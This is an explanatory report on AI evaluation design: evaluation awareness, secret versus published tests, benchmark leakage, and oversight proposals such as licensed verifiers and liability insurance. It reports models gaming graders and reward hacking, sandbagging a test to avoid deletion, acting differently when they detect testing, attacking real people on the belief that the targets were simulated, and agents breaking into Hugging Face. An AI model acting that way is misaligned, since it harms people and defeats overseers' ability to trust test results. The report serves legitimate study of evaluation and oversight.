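Anthropic tries to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. An investigator reviews transcripts of automated audits using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

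In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that these figures come from Anthropic's own safety report, and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audits made Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares tests with real use for six models working as agents on long tasks. The agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

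The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the true objective or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test scenario that tempts the model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

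The two results are compatible, because that line reveals both that there is a test and that it measures behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one scenario, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in earlier work. Its findings are very tentative, according to peralice. In another task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

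A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

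XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or better recognition of the test. A good score can't settle the question, because either would produce one.

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem than the one the IIHS faced with cars strengthened only on the side it tested. Those cars' ratings overstated protection on the untested side, so a cautious buyer could adjust them downward. Recognising a test can raise or lower an AI model's score, and the direction may differ between models or between tests of the same model.

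The worst case would be a model that hides what it can do or how it would act. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested might appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid being deleted, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Testers looking for dangerous abilities assume that the model is trying to do well, which may no longer be safe to assume.

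### Models that aim at the grader

Training may teach models to pursue the score. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but the model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards, which would also raise its scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users or developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often.

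The run included no safety training, so the versions differed from the product OpenAI sold. One run of one model also can't show how common the tendency is. But the result fits what happened in a July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Ford's engineers studied how the IIHS scored its tests, whereas an AI model can itself learn how to score well. Someone who wanted to know why one Ford cab lacked steel bars could ask the company or look under the truck, but a developer may not know that its model has learned to do what the grader rewards. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI therefore wants test reports to describe how the testers checked for reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut without showing the behaviour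 that the test should measure.

An AI tester can insist on testing the released model, just as the IIHS buys its cars from dealers. That would have prevented the confusion over Maverick, but the released model may still act differently in use than it does in tests. Hsu and Arnesen could check for this because OpenAI has records of what its agents do for customers. Outside testers rarely have such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), also from OpenAI, explores whether public collections of real conversations could help outside testers, since models may recognise hand-written test questions as tests.

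## Should the test be published, drawn at random or rotated?

Carmakers could strengthen the driver's side alone because the IIHS had published exactly how it would crash the car. If a tester hid its plans or changed them often, companies couldn't prepare so narrowly, but they would also find it harder to learn what needed fixing. Economists studied this tradeoff in schools, hospitals and workplaces long before anyone ranked AI models.

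### Why effort goes to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. The worker has limited time and attention, so a bigger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. The paper's example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, writing and speaking. Teachers may also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

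Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the critics can be right to prefer a fixed wage. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be.

For a crash tester, this would mean attaching less importance to its ratings. That seems wrong for cars, because the tests improved the parts they covered without visibly weakening the others. Even the Toyota RAV4's neglected passenger side rated no worse than its driver's side had before the repair.

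### Ten weaknesses and two tests

The other obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. An invented example shows when this works. A product has ten weaknesses, and each costs its maker 1 to fix. A tester checks two of them, and the maker pays a penalty for each of the two it hasn't fixed.

If the tester announces which two weaknesses it will check, the maker fixes those two whenever the penalty is more than 1 and ignores the other eight. If the tester secretly draws two at random, it has a 20% chance of checking any given weakness. An unfixed weakness then costs the maker a fifth of the penalty on average. Because the ten weaknesses are alike, the maker fixes all of them if the penalty is more than 5 and none if it is less.

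| Penalty for each failed test | Fixes if the tests are announced | Fixes if the tests are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 5 | 2 | 10 |

Secrecy therefore helps only when the penalty is high. At a penalty of 3, it would leave the product with ten weaknesses instead of eight. The tester can make secrecy work at a lower penalty by checking more. With five secret checks, the maker would fix everything at any penalty above 2.

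The gap is also fivefold when the maker wins an award only by passing both tests. The award must be worth more than 2 to justify preparing for announced tests, and more than 10 to justify preparing for secret ones.

Real fixes don't all cost the same. At a penalty of 3, a maker facing two secret tests would still fix any weakness that cost less than 0.6 to fix. Secret tests therefore encourage makers to adopt cheap fixes everywhere, while announcing the tests can get them to adopt expensive ones in a few places. Ford's steel bars cost $50 to $58 each, so even a small chance of a test might have persuaded the company to fit them on every cab.

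*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing exams to the policing of speeding drivers. Pupils who find learning hard do best if they know exactly what the exam will require, because a vaguer incentive may be too weak to make them study, while more able pupils do better with a vaguer standard. A testing body faces both kinds of company. Volvo had been designing for small overlap crashes since the 1980s and would probably have coped with a secret test, but companies starting from nothing needed a specific target.

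Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, add that workers dislike risk and know which tasks they find easier, while their employers don't. In their model, some workers find the first of two tasks easier and others the second. If the employer publishes a simple rate of pay for each task, it cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer therefore writes two pay scales, one favouring each task, and chooses between them by a coin toss whose result the worker learns only after doing the work. A cautious worker does some of both tasks to avoid depending on the coin.

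The employer must pay workers more under this scheme to compensate them for the extra risk. A published scheme is better if workers have no private knowledge or aren't cautious enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks.

In the invented example, a cautious maker would start fixing things at a penalty somewhat below 5. Real companies probably vary in how cautious they are. A carmaker with 20 models can expect good and bad luck to even out, so a random test may not worry it much. An AI developer with one flagship model has more to lose from a single unlucky draw.

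### Whether a coin toss would have fixed the passenger's side

The IIHS encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first. Because it had announced that it would crash that side, strengthening it paid off if a bad rating would cost the carmaker more than the changes. If the IIHS had instead tossed a coin for each model in 2012 to decide which side to crash, strengthening either side would have paid off only if a bad rating cost more than twice as much as the changes.

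Many companies repaired the driver's side, so a bad rating evidently cost them more than repairing one side. Nobody knows whether it cost them twice as much as that repair. Volkswagen took years to repair even the announced side of its American Passat, so if a coin toss had decided which side was tested, the slower companies might have waited longer and left both sides weak.

Choosing the side by coin toss would also have given both sides equal weight, although every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. The IIHS's advice was therefore reasonable for the first few years, but the institute set no date for the second stage. It could have announced in 2012 that it would choose the side at random from 2015. Carmakers would have known which side to fix first and how long they had to fix the other. By 2015 their engineers would also have known how to strengthen one corner, which should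 have made strengthening the second cheaper.

### Euro NCAP's spot checks

A tester can also publish the range of possible tests but keep secret which few it will run. Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-rating programme, does this for automatic braking. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues explain that a system tuned to a few exact test conditions could score well but do worse after small, realistic changes. Palao and Schram work for Euro NCAP, so they are partly criticising their own earlier tests.

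In one Euro NCAP test, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The test used to have four versions, all with the same combination of speeds and the same point of impact. Since January 2026 it has covered eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. Running every combination on every car model would take too long, so the manufacturer predicts the result for each combination and Euro NCAP picks a few at random to check.

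The manufacturer gives each cell a colour, from green, which is worth a full point, down to red, which is worth nothing. It can base the predictions on approved computer simulations, which Euro NCAP calls virtual testing, or simply claim them. Under the rules in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), failed checks reduce the score as follows:

| Checks passed out of five | Score kept with virtual testing | Score kept with the manufacturer's own claims |
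|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a car does well in 80 cells out of 100 and fails in the other 20. Its maker can report this accurately and score 80, or claim to do well in all 100. If it claims all 100, five random checks will expose one false claim on average. Under the rule for virtual testing, the exaggerating maker still scores 80 on average, the same as an honest one. Under the rule for unsupported claims, it averages only about 66, because it has roughly a one in four chance of failing at least two checks and scoring zero.

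The rule for virtual testing therefore doesn't by itself penalize exaggeration. Euro NCAP relies on separate requirements for the simulations, and if a simulation doesn't meet them, it treats the predictions as unsupported claims.

Spot checks of this kind need lower stakes than the secret tests in the invented example, where each failure brought a fixed penalty. One failed spot check reduces the credit for the whole grid, so a handful of checks can make every cell worth getting right.

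Euro NCAP also varies the conditions of its tests. About 80% of the marks come from a standard range of speeds and positions, 10% from a harder range and 10% from added disturbances. In one disturbance, a human takes over the steering from a robot four seconds before the expected impact and may look at a phone instead of the road. In another, the target car stands at an angle. For some pedestrian tests, Euro NCAP can also draw street clutter at random from its published list, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), so the manufacturer can't know in advance which entry it will face.

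Rain, fog and low sun are harder to stage. Euro NCAP gives a car credit for coping with them based on the manufacturer's field data, and runs no track test to check it. These conditions carry few marks, but they may be where cameras perform worst.

A car that braked for shadows could do very well in these tests. Euro NCAP therefore requires manufacturers whose systems cut the car's speed by more than 35 km/h to show that false alarms are rare in normal driving.

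Euro NCAP uses the same method for injuries. According to its *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact*, the manufacturer predicts how badly a pedestrian's head would be injured by hitting each point of a grid marked on the car, and the laboratory tests some of those points.

An AI developer could likewise predict how often its model would fail in each of several hundred kinds of situation, and an outside tester could check a few dozen. The developer would then have a reason to look for weaknesses that the tester hadn't thought of. The tester would need to repeat each check many times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

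### Hidden questions and public methods

AI testers more often hide the questions themselves. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rule private, but publishing what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Testing bodies would hide a test's content mainly because models memorise it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

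The owner of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades. NIST, the US standards agency, tests companies' face recognition software on secret images and publishes the results, including any demographic bias. Stanford, by contrast, publishes almost everything about its HELM benchmark, which lets outsiders check it but also lets developers train on it.

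AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives developers practice prompts and grades their models on hidden prompts covering the same kinds of harm. A model that had only memorised good answers to the practice prompts should do worse on the hidden ones, so comparing the two scores is a rough check for memorisation. Developers still know which kinds of harm the test covers and can train only for those.

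ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has public puzzles for practice and more than one held-out test set. Its organisers use a "semi-private" set for commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending the puzzles to those servers. They keep a fully private set for a competition whose entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection. The private set is less likely to leak, but the organisers can use it only for programs they can run themselves.

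Truong and colleagues want to hide the scoring rule too, because developers can design for a known formula. Hiding the rule is harder to defend, because outsiders are more likely to notice mistakes in a rule they can read. The IIHS's first scoring rule for back-seat belts, for example, gave an artificial advantage to cars with high belts.

### A game between tester and developer

Hiding the questions may also change what a developer decides to build. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues study this as a game. The tester first publishes how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then builds a model, and the tester draws the tasks and publishes the score. The tester knows only some of the many tasks that matter to society.

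If the tester draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by maximising its average score across the tasks it thinks might be on the list. It will therefore train for a task the tester has never heard of if it suspects the tester might know about it. This gives the tester an advantage whenever developers overestimate what the tester knows.

The result depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove this limit on how far the developer's model can fall short of the best possible one:

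shortfall ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). No model can fall short by more than B anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when D is below 0.25. A developer that badly misjudges what society needs could still build the wrong model.

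A test with one task is also very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks typically vary by 20 points around its average, a single task would give a result about 20 points off, and the average of four tasks would be about 10 points off. More tasks make the score steadier but show the developer more of what the tester cares about.

This leak grows with every round. If the tester has revealed n tasks out of N, the limit on the shortfall becomes:

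shortfall ≤ 4 × B × n ÷ (n + N)

With 400 possible tasks, this guarantee provides no assurance after about 33 rounds if each round reveals four tasks, or after seven if each reveals 20.

Fresh questions of the same kinds don't stop this leak, because they still show which skills the test rewards. The tester has to keep using incident reports, users' complaints and audits of the test's coverage to find kinds of task it has missed. The IIHS does this when it designs new tests around deaths in cars with good ratings.

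Rotating the test makes the developer's old information less useful over time. If the tester replaces a tenth of its mix of tasks each round and reveals four tasks a round, the developer never has more than about 40 tasks' worth of useful information.

Truong and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They identified eight underlying skills, and the simulated tester knew only the tasks that used four of them. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of effort to divide among the skills.

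Under a random test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result. It fell short under a published test, no matter how many tasks the tester announced. Over 200 rounds, the shortfall kept growing if the tester never updated its mix, but peaked and then declined if the tester did update it. Results were worst when the tester revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which the paper describes as the normal state of many benchmarks.

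The developers in this experiment were simulated, so it can't show how companies would respond. The paper's advice on the number of tasks is also hard to use. If U is the number of tasks the tester updates in each round and σ is the typical variation between task scores, the best number to draw is:

σ × U ÷ (√U − σ)

With 40 updated tasks and a variation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives two tasks. A score from two tasks would typically be about 21 points out of 100 away from the model's true average, which is far too imprecise for ranking models. The formula gives so few because it adds the score's squared error to the shortfall, treating the two as equally important.

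More importantly, the model leaves out the cost of doing the work. It assumes that the developer picks the AI system with the best expected score, so a secret test never leads the developer to do nothing. This is fair for general ability, which developers pay for anyway because customers want it. Safety work is easier to skip, so the example of the ten weaknesses is probably a better guide there. A secret safety test with only a small penalty may achieve nothing.

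### What secrecy and rotation cost

Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from examining it. Scale AI, which supplies training data and ranks AI models, keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards private. Other researchers therefore can't confirm its results, study the models' mistakes or check whether a model has already seen the questions. A wrong answer in the answer key could go unnoticed for years. A tester can limit this problem by publishing questions when it retires them.

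Rotation makes scores harder to compare. If last year's model scored 85% and this year's scores 80% on new questions, the model may be worse or the test may be harder. AI testers can run the old model on the new questions if the developer still makes it available, which is much cheaper than buying and crashing an old car. They can also repeat some questions from year to year, but this exposes those questions for longer.

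Using a secret test can also leak it. A teenager who takes the SAT remembers a few questions at most, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the full text of every question. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people. SEAL tries to exclude models that may already have been exposed to its prompts.

Scores can also reveal a hidden test. Truong and colleagues cite research in which groups pool their results to work out a hidden scoring rule, a practice that favours those with better-informed partners. Other research they cite found that hiding the rule can make a test less accurate if the tester doesn't know what the companies believe about the rule. Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, limits what scores reveal by basing the final ranking on a hidden dataset separate from the one used for feedback during the contest.

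Carmakers need time to respond to a new test, and two years' notice of the small overlap test wasn't enough for most of them. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) came out in March, ten months before the new ratings began, but manufacturers had already taken part in three years of preparatory work. A surprise crash test would show buyers which cars were weak, but many carmakers wouldn't be able to fix their cars' structure until the next redesign.

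AI developers can often retrain a model in weeks or months, so tests of AI models can change much faster. The tester's resources may then limit how often they change. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds every year.

### Who holds the questions

A secret test is fair only if the organisation that holds it gives no developer privileged access. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was meant to resist gaming. But OpenAI, whose models it tested, had paid for it and could see most of it. Emrani (2025), in *The Benchmarks Game*, cites the case as an example of privileged access undermining trust. He runs a company that sells AI evaluation tools, so he benefits if buyers lose faith in public benchmarks, but the concern is reasonable.

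Epoch AI held back a set of FrontierMath problems as a check, and OpenAI was to receive them without the solutions. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath data. It then announced, before any independent verification, that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But withholding the solutions is only a partial safeguard, because a company that can read the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them, or see which branches of mathematics they cover and train for those. A verbal promise is also hard for outsiders to check. Critics faulted Epoch AI for being slow to disclose the funding, according to a press report that Truong and colleagues cite.

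Scale AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models. Its clients could receive training tasks that resemble the test even if nobody intended to favour them.

An insurer-funded testing body would have less reason to favour one developer, because its funders would lose money whenever a model they insured failed. A government agency such as NIST is another option, but either would need written rules on who may see the questions. The IIHS offers little guidance on this because it publishes its test protocols.

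### When the model may recognise the test

Hidden questions keep information from the developer, but a model can recognise a test it has never seen if it looks like other tests. Some remedies for narrow preparation therefore help much less with evaluation awareness:

| Remedy | Effect on a developer that prepares for the test | Effect if the model may recognise the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Prevents memorising | Little, if they still look like test questions |
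| New questions of the same kind | Prevents memorising | Little, for the same reason |
| New kinds of task | Makes narrow training less useful | Some, until models have learned to recognise them |
| Random checks of the developer's predictions | Makes false claims risky | Some, if the checks include records of real use |
| Tasks copied from real use | Rewards what users need | Substantial, because there is less to recognise |
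| Records of real use | Leaves no fixed test to prepare for | Greatest, because the model is not in a test |

Publishing the design has a drawback here that Truong and colleagues don't discuss. A published protocol can end up in the training data for developers' next models, which may then become better at recognising the test and its purpose. Recognising the purpose seems to matter more, judging by OpenAI's experiments with agents.

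A tester could publish the list of things it checks and pick one at random for each task, without telling the developer or the model in advance which one it picked. It could use the same long office task to check whether an agent stays within its permissions, reports its own mistakes or protects a password.

Insurers could help outside testers copy real use by requiring records of it as a condition of cover, with customers' private details removed. Even then, a few artificial details can reveal a test. Euro NCAP addresses a similar problem by using a human driver, whose steering is less steady than a robot's.

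Records of real use can't replace staged tests for rare disasters, because the aim is to find the danger before the first disaster happens. In a staged test, a tester can give the model the same hidden task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publish both results. A large difference would show that the model's behaviour depends on those signs, but a small one would be less informative because the model might have recognised the test both times.

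## Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

An outside tester needs access to an AI developer's systems and a reason to report its findings honestly. Two American proposals try to provide both. Under one, the government would license private verifiers for developers to hire. Under the other, developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurers would check the developers' systems.

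### Private verifiers with a public licence

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" of this kind in 2023. As Weil describes Hadfield's idea, developers must pay private regulators to oversee them, and the government licenses those regulators and holds them to its safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a similar scheme and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations.

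Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Automatic braking provides some evidence for their view, since the IIHS made its test harder within a few years, while the government is proposing to delay its own rule until 2031.

Three states have considered the idea. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in this year's session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study independent verification organisations.

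Connecticut has gone furthest. Its governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The bill requires the state's consumer protection department to run a pilot programme and lets it approve up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to Weil, a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

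The pilot covers compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, so it will provide little evidence on whether private verifiers can judge catastrophic risks. Results will also take time, because the law's provisions take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire an IVO. It covers companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An earlier draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

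The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control.

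The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use.

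Sending the report to both parties at once is a useful safeguard because the developer cannot ask for changes to the final version before the government sees it. The bill also lets the government order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the IIHS occasionally repeats a carmaker's crash test.

Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Every car in an IIHS test goes through the same crash, but two IVOs could examine the same model in different ways. A developer could compare their methods before deciding which to hire.

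To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. This risk would give the IVO a reason to report too many problems rather than too few, which would partly offset its interest in pleasing the developer.

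The rules on payment are weaker. The bill also requires a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and it forbids the developer from tying the auditor's payment to the result. The section on IVOs has no such rule and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Commerce Department would write later.

An IVO would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, however careless the assessment had been. Some protection may be necessary, because one such claim could bankrupt a small testing firm, and few firms would want to take that risk. But immunity this broad would leave the loss of a licence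 as the main penalty for a bad assessment.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Generally applicable state laws would stay in force, so people harmed by a model could presumably still sue its developer. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive too, since it deals with other laws.

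Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI endorsed the independent audits, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

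### Weil's case for insurers

Weil expects IVOs to be lenient because developers would choose and pay them. A developer can hire whichever verifier seems most likely to approve its precautions, so verifiers competing for contracts lower their standards, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would make matters worse by giving the developer a reason to do only what the certificate required. Carmakers did much the same when they strengthened only the side of the car that the IIHS tested.

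The government could revoke the licences of lax verifiers. Weil replies that it would need enough expertise to challenge their technical judgments, and that a government with such expertise would have little need for private verifiers. He overstates this point, because checking a sample of the work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. That is why the IIHS can rely on carmakers for some of its crash tests.

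Weil would instead make frontier developers carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, perhaps with help from an outside testing firm, and could refuse to continue the policy until the developer fixed a problem. If the insurer misjudged the risk, it would have to pay the claims.

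Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company rather than one model. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would base the price on test results, training compute and how the developer releases its models. They would charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate, so a developer could save money by letting the insurer see more.

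Insurers have little experience of large AI losses, but Weil notes that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had loss records for either. An insurer needs a price at which it is willing to take the risk, not the exact probability of an accident, and it can set that price high when there is little evidence.

The main difficulty is that the developer would also choose and pay its insurer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. An insurer needs at least $10 million a year to cover that risk. A rival that charges only $6 million will win the contract. It has about a 90% chance of collecting $60 million over ten years without a claim, and its managers may have earned bonuses throughout that time for underpricing the policy.

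Frequent losses would quickly show that an insurer was charging too little, but rare ones might not show it until it was too late. Regulators could require the insurer to hold more capital, but they would first have to recognise that its premiums were too low. That takes some of the AI expertise that Weil hopes the government can do without.

### What the IIHS and UL can support

Weil attributes the honesty of IIHS ratings to insurers' having money at stake. However, the insurers that jointly fund the IIHS price policies and pay claims, while the IIHS does neither. A carmaker that dislikes its rating can't replace the IIHS with a more lenient rater, whereas an AI developer could change insurers. The record of the IIHS is therefore stronger evidence for joint funding by companies that do not sell the product than for leaving the assessment to a single insurer that competes for the developer's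 business.

The IIHS also depends on car buyers wanting to protect themselves and their families. Weil argues that customer demand will do much less for AI safety, because many of the people harmed will be neither developers nor customers. For example, a rogue model might attack a company that has never used it. If he is right, published ratings alone would put less pressure on AI developers than they put on carmakers. But liability insurers would have the developer as their customer, so they could raise its premium or demand changes directly, which car insurers cannot do to carmakers.

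A financial stake did not ensure that the IIHS chose the right tests either. Its members insured people who rode in the passenger seat, and the institute knew that some carmakers were strengthening only the driver's side, but it took five years to start rating the passenger side. Paying claims gives insurers a reason to measure risks accurately, but they can still measure too few of them.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a harder case for Weil, because manufacturers pay for its tests today and people still trust its mark. He explains that the buyers of an electrical product are usually the people it might hurt, so manufacturers need a test that buyers can believe. This is plausible for a toaster, although fires also spread to neighbours who did not choose the product.

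UL's record suggests that manufacturers can pay a tester without compromising it if the fee is the same whether or not the product passes. Congress could easily extend the FRONTIER Act's ban on result-based payment from auditors to IVOs. That would remove the most direct incentive to pass everyone, but a developer could still hire a different IVO the following year.

### When insurance reduces harm

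Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore compares how much moral hazard increases harm with how much the insurer's efforts to prevent losses reduce it. Insurance makes an activity safer than it would be without insurance only if the reduction is larger.

Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if policymakers favour insurance. He finished the research before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it.

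In Trout's framework, insurance can help only if something has already weakened the company's incentive to be careful. If courts made a company pay for all the harm it caused, and the company judged its risks correctly, it would already take every worthwhile precaution. In Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he finds several reasons to think that AI developers fall short of this:

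- They are racing for a huge market, which makes delay expensive.
- Rivals can copy their safety research, so each company pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit.
- A serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power, but each company would rather let the others pay to prevent one.
- Young companies tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and the one most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.
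- A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award.

An invented example shows why the last reason matters. A developer has $50 billion in assets, and a disaster would cost other people $200 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion would make the disaster less likely by one percentage point. It would save society $2 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only $500 million on average, and the developer doesn't take it.

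Suppose an insurer covers losses between $50 billion and $200 billion. The developer still stands to lose its $50 billion, so the policy doesn't make it less careful. The insurer stands to lose $150 billion, and the precaution would save it $1.5 billion on average. The insurer can make the precaution a condition of cover or cut the premium by enough to pay for it.

A policy that covered the first $50 billion of losses would be much more dangerous, because the developer would lose nothing in any accident up to that size. The insurer would have to watch the developer closely to make up for its lost incentive to prevent accidents.

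Whether an insurer uses its opportunity to reduce risk depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer involved, and on the structure of the market. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, require customers to bear part of each loss, and refuse to pay those who break the policy's terms. It can also pay for safety research, but in a market split among many insurers, its rivals would get much of the benefit.

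Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer that covers the few largest developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. He doubts that this will happen by itself and wants a carefully designed law that requires the developers to be insured. The law would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise, Google could comply by insuring itself.

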